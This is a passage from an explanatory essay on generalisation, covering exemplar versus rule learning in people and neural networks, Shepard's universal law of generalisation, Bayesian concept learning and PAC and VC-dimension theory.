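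According to Wu and colleagues, the arguments "have largely been settled in favor of hybrid models", which psychologists can interpret in terms of either rules or similarity. Bayesian concept learning, for example, weighs many possible rules at once and produces answers that look like judgements of similarity. The distinction between prototypes and exemplars has also become less sharp. Vanpaemel and Navarro (2007), in *Representational shifts during category learning*, treat them as the two extremes of one class of models. Between these extremes, the shopper could store her hard bad mango, the average of her two soft bad ones and the average of the good ones. These three points are enough to label all six mangoes correctly.

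This settlement is incomplete because a model that people can interpret either way explains why the old experiments were inconclusive, but not what a particular person does at a particular moment. Much of the research has now turned to that question.

### What changes with practice

In *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, Johansen and Palmeri (2002) followed individuals instead of averaging over groups. In a series of experiments, they tracked how each person classified new items while learning to sort objects into categories. They chose these items because different kinds of product lead to different patterns of answers. They then checked whether a model based on rules, prototypes or exemplars best fitted the answers.

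People differed, but their answers changed systematically. Early on, they tended to use a single informative feature, as if following a simple rule. In an example from Thalmann and Schulz, a person might decide that anyone with a small nose belongs to family A. Later, people paid attention to several features, and their answers were consistent with comparing items with stored exemplars. Johansen and Palmeri considered this strong evidence that people come to use different information. They were much more cautious about whether the underlying representation changes, which they called "a far thornier issue".

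Later work supports the move from one feature to several better than the move to exemplars in particular. Chen and colleagues had 44 students learn two categories of cartoon robots with four features each, such as straight or curly antennae. If each feature is coded as 1 or 0, the prototypes were 1111 for category A and 0000 for category B. Two members of A were especially informative:

- Robot 1110 is close to A's prototype. But among the individual training robots, it shares three features with only one other member of A, and with two members of B.
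- Robot 1010 is halfway between the prototypes. It shares three features with two other members of A and with no member of B.

Someone using prototypes should therefore do better on 1110, and someone using exemplars should do better on 1010. The students did about equally well on both in the first half of training and better on 1110 in the second half, which suggests a shift towards prototypes. But the evidence is fairly weak. The difference in the second half was borderline significant (p = 0.050), and over the whole experiment the exemplar model fitted better for 26 of the 44 students. Chen and colleagues had also designed the categories to have clear prototypes, and they did not fit a rule model, so they could not have detected an early stage of rule use.

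The brain-imaging study *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* found that signs of both prototypes and exemplars grew during learning, mainly in the second half, with no shift from one to the other. This fits the idea that people begin with simple rules and then build up several kinds of similarity-based knowledge in parallel.

Some of the variation comes from differences between learners. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, describe an earlier task by McDaniel and colleagues, in which people learned to predict one number from another. The correct relationship was V-shaped, but training covered only the region near the bottom of the V. Everyone could predict new values within that region. Outside it, the people who had learned the rule continued the two arms of the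 V upwards, while the others kept predicting values no higher than those they had seen. In university courses, the rule learners did no better than the others on exam questions about familiar material, but did better on questions that applied that material to something new.

Herzog and Goldwater gave people five such tasks and three tests of working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. They found that people had a general tendency towards rules or exemplars across the tasks, and that this tendency was unrelated to working memory. They do not consider the tendency a fixed trait like intelligence, because a simple instruction can probably make people switch.

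### Rules and exemplars in neural networks

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned this psychological question into a test for machines in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", and then has to name a green circle. Colour is the only useful clue, so both a rule-based and an exemplar-based learner should answer "dax". Dasgupta and colleagues call this the *zero-shot* condition because the learner has never seen a circle.

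In the *partial exposure* condition, the learner also sees a purple circle called a "fep". A learner looking for the simplest rule takes this as further evidence that colour matters and shape does not, so it still calls the green circle a "dax". But a learner that compares whole objects now finds the green circle as similar to the purple circle as to the green diamond, so "fep" is as good an answer as "dax". Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure.

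Neural networks of the time showed a clear exemplar bias. One small network learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It was 84 per cent accurate on reviews containing "film" when it had seen none in training, but only 30 per cent after partial exposure. An exemplar learner with no preference between features would have scored about 50 per cent. The network scored lower because it also favoured the presence of "film", which was easier to learn than the sentiment of a review.

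Because of the bias, removing training data can sometimes improve a network's accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues trained an image network to recognise men in photographs of celebrities, leaving out all the blond men, and then tested it on blond men. It was right 60 per cent of the time. When they also removed the blond women from the training photographs, accuracy rose to 75 per cent, because the network no longer had examples linking blond hair with women.

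The test measures how many features affect a learner's answers, not what the learner stores. The generalised context model, for example, stores only exemplars. With equal attention to colour and shape and $c = 10$, it calls the green circle a "dax" with a probability of almost exactly 50 per cent. The probability rises above 99.9 per cent when all its attention is on colour, and the test would then classify the model as rule-based. Dasgupta and colleagues define the two biases by the number of features used, so their results still hold, but a network with an exemplar bias need not contain a list of its training examples.

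Networks can learn more than rules about single features and overall similarity. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) reports that some networks could handle test items that shared no features with the training items. In one task, they recognised patterns such as ABB, in which the second word is repeated, whatever the words were. The product here is a structure that stays the same when one word replaces another. Otsuka (2026), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, treats this general kind of invariance as a separate mathematical approach to concepts, alongside abstraction, similarity and functions.

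### Whether stored cases are general

Nearest neighbour is a hard case for the product sense, because the mangoes it stores are particular examples, which amount to a generalisation only when combined with a distance measure. Different measures produce different generalisations from the same examples. A mango at (0.85, 0.5), for instance, is closest to the bad mango at (0.9, 0.9) if distance is measured by colour alone, but to the good one at (0.4, 0.5) if it is measured by softness alone.

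So nearest neighbour does have a general product, but the general part may not come from the examples. In the simplest version, a programmer chooses the distance measure before seeing any mangoes. The process of generalisation then contributes only particular cases, not the measure that makes them apply to others. But in the generalised context model, the attention weights can be fitted to data. A shopper who learns from experience that softness matters more than colour has learned something general, even if everything else she remembers is about individual mangoes.

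### Weights and prompts

Language models raise a similar problem. They can acquire information through training, which changes their weights, or from the prompt, the text they receive in use. Learning from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. If both routes supply the same information, one might expect the same generalisations.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each input contained 12 labelled examples followed by an item to label. In one version, the labels stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store them in its weights, and the 12 examples didn't help. In the other, the categories and labels changed with every input, so the network had to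 use the examples in the input. Chan and colleagues then gave both networks the partial exposure test.

The network always followed the rule when the information was in its weights, but when the information was in context it chose the two possible labels about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. Dasgupta and colleagues had found a different result for weights in other kinds of network, so storing information in weights does not in itself produce either sort of generalisation.

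The result for context also varied with training data and model size. When Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on inputs that required a rule, it learned to follow rules in context too. They also tested language models, using colour and shape words as inputs and nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based, while one with a billion was almost purely exemplar-based. Their explanation is that language is full of rule-like patterns, which only larger models pick up. They did not test how these language models generalise from information in their weights, because that would have meant controlling the training data.

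Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared how language models generalise from the same invented facts when these are given in the prompt or through fine-tuning, a further round of training. The models could generally draw several kinds of inference more flexibly from the prompt. One kind was reversal, such as working out from "A is larger than B" that B is smaller than A. There were exceptions, including cases in which fine-tuned models also managed reversals.

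More recent work shows that the two stores can also operate together. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies networks trained to predict the next symbol in random sequences from a fixed number of sources. A network can do this by counting how often symbols follow each other in the current sequence, which also works for a new source. Alternatively, it can identify which training source produced the sequence and apply what it has memorised about that source. With an intermediate number of training sources, a network may first learn the general method and later move towards the memorised one, because that further reduces its training error.

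In all these cases, how a model treats a new input depends on the prompt as well as the weights. The product of in-context learning is therefore better understood as the weights and the prompt together, much as the product of nearest neighbour is the stored mangoes together with a distance measure. Whatever the model generalised from the examples is lost when the prompt is removed, because the weights have not changed.

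### Comparing how general products are

Mitchell's ordering compares rules by the cases they cover. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, a framework for evaluating hypotheses that language models generate, propose a different measure. They count the cases for which a hypothesis makes any definite prediction. If $S$ is an agreed set of possible cases and $D_f$ is the part of it on which hypothesis $f$ makes predictions, then its generality is

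$$G(f) = \frac{|D_f|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose the shopper measures colour and softness to one decimal place, which allows 121 different mangoes. Without a distance measure, her six records cover 6 of the 121, or about 5 per cent. The five products in the table all cover 100 per cent, as does a rectangle of any size, because a prediction of "bad" counts as much as a prediction of "good". This percentage therefore distinguishes a list of memorised cases from a generalisation, but it cannot rank the shopper's generalisations.

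He and colleagues illustrate it with a function that returns 1 for each of the inputs 1, 10 and 100. They rank four hypotheses from least to most general: a table of the three known pairs, reversing the digits of a whole number, dividing a number by itself, and always answering 1. They argue that each hypothesis applies to a larger set of numbers than the one before, which is not quite right, because digit reversal works for 0 and division does not. Counting the numbers does not help, since the set of real numbers has the same cardinality with or without 0. In practice they use a finite set $S$, which avoids the counting problem but makes the ranking depend on the choice of $S$. They accept this dependence, and point out that digit reversal would be more general than division if $S$ included strings of text.

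The most general hypothesis is the one that always gives the same answer, which may seem strange. He and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued hypotheses that could be proved wrong in more ways. A hypothesis that makes a prediction for every case could be wrong in any of them, so it deserves more trust if it survives many tests. If the shopper had bought only the three good mangoes, "all mangoes are good" would have fitted her records and covered every possible case, and the next bad mango would have refuted it.

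## Generalisation as an operation in people and animals: responding to new stimuli

Psychologists usually study the operation of generalisation by training an animal or person to respond to one stimulus and then presenting new ones. Plotting the strength of the response against the difference between the training stimulus and each new one gives a *generalisation gradient*.

### The first gradients

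Ivan Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at a signal by regularly following it with food or with acid in the mouth. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, reported that a dog trained with a tone of 1,000 cycles per second also salivated at many other tones, but less the further their pitch was from the original. Similarly, a dog trained with a touch on one patch of skin also salivated at touches elsewhere, but less the further they were from that patch. Pavlov thought this was useful to animals because natural signals vary. For example, the sound of a predator changes with its distance and the tension of its vocal cords, and its prey needs to flee from all the variants.

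The most famous gradients come from an experiment that Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published in 1956. They trained four groups of pigeons to peck at a lit disc, using one colour for each group: 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (green to orange). Pecking earned food at irregular intervals, a schedule that keeps birds pecking long after the food stops. In the test, the birds got no food, and the disc was lit at eleven wavelengths in random order. Each group pecked most at its own training colour. The pecking rate fell smoothly and fairly symmetrically on either side of that colour, and was much lower 40 nanometres away.

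### Spread of learning or failure to discriminate

Pavlov believed that similar stimuli excite neighbouring places in the cortex, and that when training strengthens the response at one place, the excitation spreads to the places around it. The American psychologist Clark Hull left the brain out of his theory but agreed that learning spreads to similar stimuli, and that the spread is innate. If they were right, an animal trained with one tone should show a peaked gradient even if it has never had a reason to compare tones.

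Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade rejected this in 1946. They argued that an animal trained with one tone learns to respond to a tone of any pitch. Until it learns to tell pitches apart, it should respond equally to all of them, giving a flat gradient. They took a peak in the gradient as a sign that the animal had begun to discriminate, and generalisation as responding alike to tones it had not yet learned to tell apart.

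Guttman and Kalish's results seem to support Pavlov and Hull, since their pigeons had trained with only one colour. But Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison, in experiments published from 1960, got the opposite result with sound. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* describes two of their groups of pigeons. One earned food for pecking during a 1,000 Hz tone but not during a 950 Hz tone, and the other heard only the 1,000 Hz tone. Jenkins and Harrison then tested both groups with sounds from 300 to 3,500 Hz. The first group's pecking peaked sharply, while the second group pecked about equally at every pitch, as Lashley and Wade had predicted.

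A third group fits neither theory neatly. These birds learned that the 1,000 Hz tone meant food and silence meant none. Their gradient also peaked, but less sharply, even though they had never compared two pitches in the experiment. Having a reason to attend to the tone may have been enough to produce the peak.

One way to reconcile the results for colour and sound is that ordinary pigeons have spent their lives telling colours apart, for instance when choosing food. Several researchers therefore controlled what young birds could see or hear. *Attention & Categorization* summarises the results:

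- Riley and Leuin raised birds in light of 589 nanometres only and trained them to peck at a disc of that colour. The birds later pecked more at 569 nanometres than at 550, so their gradient sloped without any earlier experience of other colours.
- Peterson raised ducklings in the same light and tested them over a wider range. Their gradients were fairly flat compared with those of normally raised ducklings, although responding may have dropped somewhat at the colours Riley and Leuin had used.
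- Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds with a single sound, and these birds had flat gradients for pitch.

Neither theory holds in general. Some of the slope for colour seems innate, though Riley and Leuin used only two test colours, so their results show that a slope exists but little about its shape. The slope for pitch seems to depend on experience. Training with only one stimulus also affects the slope. Hearst and Koresko rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc with a vertical line on it. After two sessions, the birds pecked about 50 per cent more at a vertical line than at a horizontal one, and after fourteen sessions more than three times as much.

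There is better evidence against the simplest version of Lashley and Wade's idea, that animals respond to a new stimulus because they cannot distinguish it from the old one. When Pavlov first tried a neighbouring tone on a trained dog, the response was often much weaker than usual. As he repeated the tone, always without food or acid, the response grew until it matched the response to the original tone, and only then declined to nothing. The dog had evidently noticed the difference on the first trial, yet later responded equally to both tones. Pavlov's explanation was that novelty makes a dog investigate, which briefly suppresses salivation. If the simplest version were right, pigeons' gradients should also be steeper where they distinguish neighbouring colours better. Guttman and Kalish found no such relationship, using the measurements of pigeon vision available at the time.

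Pavlov's results also give some support to the opposing view. Rewarding one tone more than a thousand times never made a dog respond to that tone alone, but after even a single unrewarded presentation of a neighbouring tone, the dog could rapidly begin to distinguish the two. Animals seem to narrow their responses mainly by learning which similar stimuli are not rewarded.

### An effect or a process

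Pavlov used "generalization" for something that happens inside the animal during training, as "accessory reflexes" to other stimuli develop, which is closer to the process sense. According to Lashley and Wade, no such process occurs, and the animal simply has not learned enough to treat the new stimulus differently. Both sides could accept the same generalisation gradient, because it measures the response to new stimuli and not how that response came about. This is a good reason to reserve the word for observable behaviour, as Taylor and colleagues do.

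A purely behavioural definition of generalisation fails to separate a pigeon that has never attended to pitch from one that hears the differences and has learned that they do not matter. Both peck equally at every tone, but only the second is applying what it learned to a case that is new to the bird as well as to the experimenter. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find out what the animal can distinguish, for instance by starting to reward one tone and not another and seeing how fast the bird learns.

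People can change how they generalise partway through a test. After training with one rewarded and one unrewarded stimulus, animals often show *peak shift*: they respond most to a stimulus slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found peak shift in people early in a test, but the peak later disappeared and responses rose steadily along the whole range. This pattern was related to participants' inability to put the difference between the training stimuli into words. Livesey and McLaren suggest that people first relied on physical similarity, then moved to a rule they could state as they learned more from the test stimuli about what varied.

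### Shepard's law

The shape of all these gradients depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Two notes an octave apart sound more alike to people than many pairs that are closer in frequency, so a smooth curve on one scale can be bumpy on another. Roger Shepard, who proposed a "universal law of generalization" in 1987, first replaced physical scales with a *psychological space*, in which distance represents dissimilarity.

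To build such a space, a researcher measures how often people or animals confuse each pair of stimuli, or how similar they judge them to be. A computer program then places each stimulus as a point, with more similar pairs closer together. This method is called *multidimensional scaling*. Shepard's version uses only the ranking of the pairs, so it ensures that similarity falls with distance without assuming a straight line or any particular curve.

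Shepard found that the curve was close to exponential for a wide range of stimuli, including shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals, and colours seen by people and pigeons, and he explained why it should be. Suppose a young bird eats a worm of a certain colour and finds it good. Other worms of the same kind will also be good, and they occupy a region of the bird's psychological space that Shepard called the *consequential region*. The bird knows one point in the region but not where its edges are, so it has to estimate how likely a worm of a different colour is to fall inside.

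In one dimension, the region is an interval of unknown length $s$. An interval of that length can slide along the scale through a distance $s$ while still covering the first worm. It can slide through only $s-d$ while covering both the first worm and a second one at distance $d$, and if $s$ is less than $d$, it can't cover both at all. If every position is equally likely, and $p(s)$ is the probability density of the different lengths before the bird has eaten anything, the chance that the second worm is good is

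$$g(d) = \frac{\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,p(s)\,ds}.$$

If all regions had the same known length, the graph would be a straight line falling to zero. It curves because the length is unknown. When the second worm is very close to the first, nearly every candidate region covers both. At greater distances, the shorter regions can no longer cover both, and the rest are long enough that a little extra distance makes less difference.

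The least committal assumption about length, given only its average $1/k$, is the distribution with maximum entropy, $p(s) = k e^{-ks}$. Substituting it makes the top of the fraction $e^{-kd}/k$ and the bottom $1/k$, which leaves

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}.$$

If regions have an average length of 2 units, the bird should expect a worm 1 unit away to be good with a probability of 0.61, one 2 units away with 0.37, and one 4 units away with 0.14. Each further unit reduces the probability by 39 per cent. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that this assumption about the size of regions gives an exactly exponential curve, and that other reasonable assumptions give roughly the same curve.

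The argument depends on natural kinds forming connected regions. Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Things that are edible, poisonous or dangerous in the same way generally resemble each other. Genes that build this fact into perception should outlast genes that leave each animal to discover it by "trial and possibly fatal error".

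Shepard's account also changes the old dispute about discrimination. His bird can see that the second worm has a different colour, but it generalises because it does not know whether the difference matters. Honeybees are a good test of the account because they are only distantly related to mammals and birds. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (2000), Ken Cheng trained bees to find a reward at one place and tested them at places they could tell apart from it. Their responses followed Shepard's law for both distance from a landmark and direction to it.

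Experience still affects generalisation. Shepard and Kannappan put the theory into a small neural network with 20 inputs arranged in a line, like a series of pitches. Training it on input 10 produced an exponential gradient. After further training in which input 12 was also rewarded and input 9 was not, the response dropped sharply between 9 and 10. In another simulation, the network learned ten responses in turn, all with the same boundaries, and later generalised less across those boundaries even when learning something new. Lashley and Wade had a similar idea, but here learning to discriminate adjusts a gradient that already exists.

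The exponential form may not depend on Shepard's argument about natural kinds. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that it follows from shift invariance, which means roughly that moving the zero point of a perceptual scale should not change the pattern of responses. If adding any amount $a$ to all distances only multiplies every response by a constant, then $g(d+a) = c(a)\,g(d)$, and the only smooth, decaying functions that satisfy this are exponential. Frank considers this invariance inevitable for any reasonable perceptual scale, but it is a strong requirement, already very close to the conclusion. It also does not explain why animals should generalise or what determines the decay rate $k$. Shepard's argument answers both questions, since $1/k$ is the typical size of a natural kind.

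### Learning from several examples

Shepard's law covers one example and one new case. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several examples, and to concepts that are not regions of a continuous space. Their learner considers a set of hypotheses, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each one given the examples, and adds up the probabilities of those that include the new case.

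Suppose a market stall sells eight kinds of fruit. A visitor who does not speak the language hears the stallholder call a mango "zuma". The word could cover the two kinds of mango on the stall, the four tropical fruits (including the mangoes), or all eight. The visitor considers these three meanings equally likely at first. Does "zuma" apply to the papaya, which is tropical but not a mango?

If the stallholder picks examples at random from whatever the word covers, each fruit it covers has a probability of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 under the three meanings. The mango is therefore more likely to come up if the meaning is narrow. To get the probability of each meaning after one example, the visitor divides each of these numbers by their total, 7/8. After three examples, all mangoes, the visitor cubes the numbers first and then divides each by the new total.

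| "Zuma" covers | Number of fruits | Before any example | After one mango | After three mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangoes | 2 | 1/3 | 4/7 | 64/73 |
| Tropical fruits | 4 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 8/73 |
| All the fruits | 8 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/73 |
| Chance that it covers the papaya | | 2/3 | 3/7 | 9/73 |

The probability for the papaya falls from 43 per cent after one example to 12 per cent after three, even though all three examples fit every meaning. If "zuma" meant any fruit, seeing only mangoes would be a suspicious coincidence. Wu and colleagues call this preference for narrower hypotheses the *Bayesian size principle*. The preference depends on how the examples are chosen. If the visitor had picked up three mangoes herself and asked about each one, the answers would be "yes" under all three meanings, and the probability for the papaya would stay at 2/3.

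Here the product is the set of weighted hypotheses. Updating the weights is part of the process, and adding up the relevant weights to judge the papaya is the operation. A learner can do both when the papaya appears, so an observer might see only one response.

The evidence for the size principle is good but less settled than the evidence for Shepard's law. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), Peterson and Griffiths noted that the principle was still far from established as a law, but found support for it across a varied collection of data. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (2019), examined a conflict between two kinds of model. In standard exemplar models of categorisation, more examples of a category make people more likely to put a new item in it, because the item has more stored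 cases to resemble, whereas in Tenenbaum and Griffiths's model more examples narrow the concept. Hendrickson and colleagues found that people behaved differently in the two kinds of task even when the materials were the same, and neither model naturally explained both results.

### Is similarity too flexible?

Saying that people generalise to similar things explains little unless something fixes what counts as similar. Nelson Goodman made this objection in 1972. A mango and a bicycle, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on. Things are similar only in some respect, and Goodman thought that once a psychologist has said which respects matter, the word "similar" adds nothing.

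Amos Tversky's objection, from 1977, was aimed at distance in particular. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but judgements of similarity are often lopsided. People in his studies thought that North Korea was more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky proposed comparing features instead:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A).$$

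Here $S(a,b)$ is how similar $a$ is to $b$, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Similarity rises with the features the two items share and falls with those that only one of them has. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the first item's extra features reduce similarity more than the second's. Because people knew more about China, the similarity is then lower when China comes first.

The philosopher Nina Poth notes that while such theories of similarity remain disconnected, it is unclear whether they can present generalisation as a single psychological phenomenon. Tenenbaum and Griffiths tried to connect them by treating each feature as a hypothesis, namely the set of things that have it. With equal weights, the chance of generalising from $x$ to $y$ is the number of features they share divided by the number that $x$ has. Suppose two countries share two features, the well-known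 one has six others, and the less-known one has one other. The chance of generalising from the well-known country to the less-known one is 2/8, and in the opposite direction it is 2/3. One should therefore expect a sensible learner to make asymmetric judgements.

As Gentner points out, the model seems to predict the reverse of the asymmetry that psychologists normally find. "North Korea is like China" uses China as the starting point, so the model predicts that it should be a weaker statement than "China is like North Korea", yet people find it stronger. Tenenbaum and Griffiths had allowed that similarity judgements might depend on generalising in either direction, or in both. This lets the model fit the finding but restores some of the flexibility it was meant to remove.

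Tenenbaum and Griffiths also reversed the usual order of explanation, treating similarity as partly dependent on generalisation. Goodman's question then becomes which hypotheses a learner considers. If 60 is a healthy level of some hormone, 51 is a better guess than 50 for another healthy level because it is closer to 60. But if 60 is an example of a mathematical concept, 50 is the better guess, since both numbers are even and multiples of ten. The size principle determines how to weigh hypotheses but not which ones to include. For example, Gentner notes that people usually find AA more similar to BB than to AC, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths attribute to a preference for specific hypotheses. Of the 676 two-letter strings, 26 consist of a repeated letter and 51 contain an A, so the principle gives more weight to repetition than to containing an A. But exactly 26 strings begin with A, so it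 gives that hypothesis the same weight as repetition.

Wu and colleagues reply to Goodman by citing newer theories of how people build a measure of similarity to suit the context, which make the choice of respects something to study instead of an arbitrary decision. Shepard's method offers a different reply, because it measures similarity before using it. This risks circularity, because the distances come from the same sort of behaviour that they are supposed to predict. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, say that the law is hard to test for this reason, and that even for pure tones it is controversial whether a psychological space exists. Still, a space cannot fit just any data. For 120 pictures, a four-dimensional space has only 480 coordinates to account for all 7,140 pairs.

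### Tests on natural images

For a long time, most of the evidence for Shepard's law came from small sets of simple, artificial stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables. They analysed 214,200 existing judgements of how similar two pictures were, and collected 390,819 judgements of generalisation from 2,406 people in the United States. A typical question was how likely the second animal was to have a certain enzyme if the first had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from knowledge of biology.

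They placed the pictures in four-dimensional spaces and compared several curves. The table shows how much of the variation in people's judgements each curve accounted for.

| Judgements | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of animals | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| Similarity of fruits | 58% | 56% | 44% |
| Similarity of vegetables | 65% | 63% | 51% |
| Generalisation between animals | 52% | 52% | 50% |
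| Generalisation between fruits | 32% | 32% | 30% |
| Generalisation between vegetables | 20% | 19% | 18% |

The exponential curve fitted better than the straight line every time, and a much more flexible curve hardly improved on it. Marjieh and colleagues take this as direct evidence for the law. It is strong evidence that the gradient is steep at first and then levels off, but weaker evidence that it is exponential, because the quadratic curve fitted almost as well. The exponential's advantage over the straight line was also much smaller for generalisation, which the law describes, than for similarity. Some of that difference is due to noise in the ratings. When Marjieh and colleagues split the vegetable ratings for generalisation into two random halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19.

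Their exponential curves also had an adjustable floor, whereas $e^{-kd}$ falls to zero. For generalisation between vegetables, the floor was 0.38. Part of that floor may come from the way they converted ratings into probabilities, but people may also expect any two vegetables to have some chance of sharing an enzyme.

Judgements of similarity and generalisation correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables, so the two were not interchangeable. People may use different features to judge whether two vegetables look alike than to judge whether they share an enzyme. Marjieh and colleagues expect that other invented properties could produce other patterns.

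*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) examined how far people's descriptions of one figure carried over to others as the figures became less visually similar. People described tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, while interacting with others and again afterwards. A quadratic curve predicted the results best, followed by a mixture of quadratic and exponential, then the exponential alone, with a straight line clearly last. The researchers suspect that the exponential did worse than the quadratic because people can see the same abstract figure as several different things.

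## Generalisation as an operation in machine learning: accuracy on new cases from the same source

A generalisation gradient records how strongly an animal responds to a new stimulus, whether or not the response is appropriate. Researchers in machine learning mostly want to know how often a model's answers to new cases are correct. Their standard theory assumes that all cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). For the shopper, this means that future mangoes come from the same orchard as the ones in her records, and in the same proportions.

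### Low risk and a small gap

In symbols, the training error of a model $h$ on $n$ examples is

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i : h(x_i)\neq y_i\,\}\big|.$$

The *generalisation gap* is the model's risk minus its training error, $R(h)-\hat R(h)$. Someone who says a model "generalises well" may mean that its risk is low or that its gap is small, and a model can have one without the other.

A small gap between training error and risk means only that the training error is a reliable guide to the risk. In the orchard described earlier, where 16 per cent of mangoes are truly good, a rule that calls every mango bad has a risk of 16 per cent. Its training error on a few thousand mangoes will also be close to 16 per cent, so the gap is almost zero. The gap would still be almost zero in an orchard where half the mangoes are good, although the rule would do no better there than tossing a coin.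 In the first orchard, the shopper's rectangle has a training error of zero and a risk of 12 per cent, so its gap is 12 percentage points, but it is still the better rule because its risk is lower.

The difference between the generalization gap and the risk is easy to miss because papers use "generalization error" for both. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use it for the gap between training error and test error, while Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses it for the risk, which is the expected error on new cases from the same source.

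### Choosing among many models

If the shopper settles on a rule before she looks at any mangoes, its training error is a fair estimate of its risk. It stops being a fair estimate if she uses the same mangoes to choose the rule. If she tries 1,000 rules on ten mangoes, and each rule labels mangoes by tossing a coin, then each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one does. She would choose that rule because its training error is zero, but its risk is 50 per cent.

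To rule out such accidents, theorists ask for a sample on which training error is close to risk for every candidate at once. A set of models $H$ has the *uniform convergence* property if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any probability of failure $\delta$, there is a sample size $m$ large enough that

$$P\big[\,|\hat R(h)-R(h)|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } h\in H\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

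whatever distribution the cases come from. For a finite set of models, the proof takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one fixed model's training error misses its risk by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that any of the $|H|$ models misses by that much is at most $|H|$ times as large. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

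$$m \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 candidate models and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, about 2,120 examples are enough for the shopper to be 95 per cent confident that no model's training error is more than 5 percentage points away from its risk. If she picks the model with the lowest training error, its risk will then be at most 10 points above that of the best candidate, since she may have misjudged each of the two by up to 5 points. Computer scientists call such a guarantee *probably approximately correct* (PAC), where "probably" refers to the confidence level, $1-\delta$, and "approximately" to the error margin, $\varepsilon$.

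The number of examples needed depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. One model needs 738 examples and a million need 3,501. In the example of the days on which Aldo enjoyed his sport, Mitchell's format allows 973 rules, which would need 2,114 days of records. If the program considered all $2^{96}$ possible sets of days, it would need about 14,050. Restricting the format therefore greatly reduces the data needed. Both figures are pessimistic, though, because the guarantee has to cover every possible distribution, including very difficult ones.

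### Shattering and VC dimension

There are infinitely many rectangles, so the formula above does not apply to the shopper's problem. But rectangles can divide a given set of mangoes into good and bad in only a limited number of ways. A class of models *shatters* a set of points if its models can label them in every possible way. The class's *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

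Mukund (2020), in *Lecture 18*, works this out for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Four mangoes form a diamond at (0.5, 0.3), (0.5, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5). For each of the 16 ways to label them good or bad, some rectangle encloses exactly the good mangoes. Some other sets of four don't work. In an example from a Princeton University lecture, a fourth point lies among three outer points, and any rectangle around the outer three also contains the fourth. The VC dimension is still at least 4, because a single set that works is enough.

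No set of five mangoes works. The smallest rectangle around them has a mango touching each side, and at most four mangoes are needed to touch all the sides, so at least one is left over. If that one is bad and the others are good, no rectangle can separate them. The VC dimension is therefore exactly 4.

For problems with two labels, the central theorem of the field states that several properties of a model class are equivalent. According to van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 4*, a class has finite VC dimension if and only if it has the uniform convergence property, and if and only if choosing the model with the lowest training error is a reliable way to get close to the best model in the class.

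The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. Rectangles have four parameters and a VC dimension of 4, but *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves $\sin \alpha x$, which have one parameter, $\alpha$, and infinite VC dimension. This is because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any labels on suitably chosen points. Nearest neighbour also has infinite VC dimension, since it reproduces whatever labels its stored examples have.

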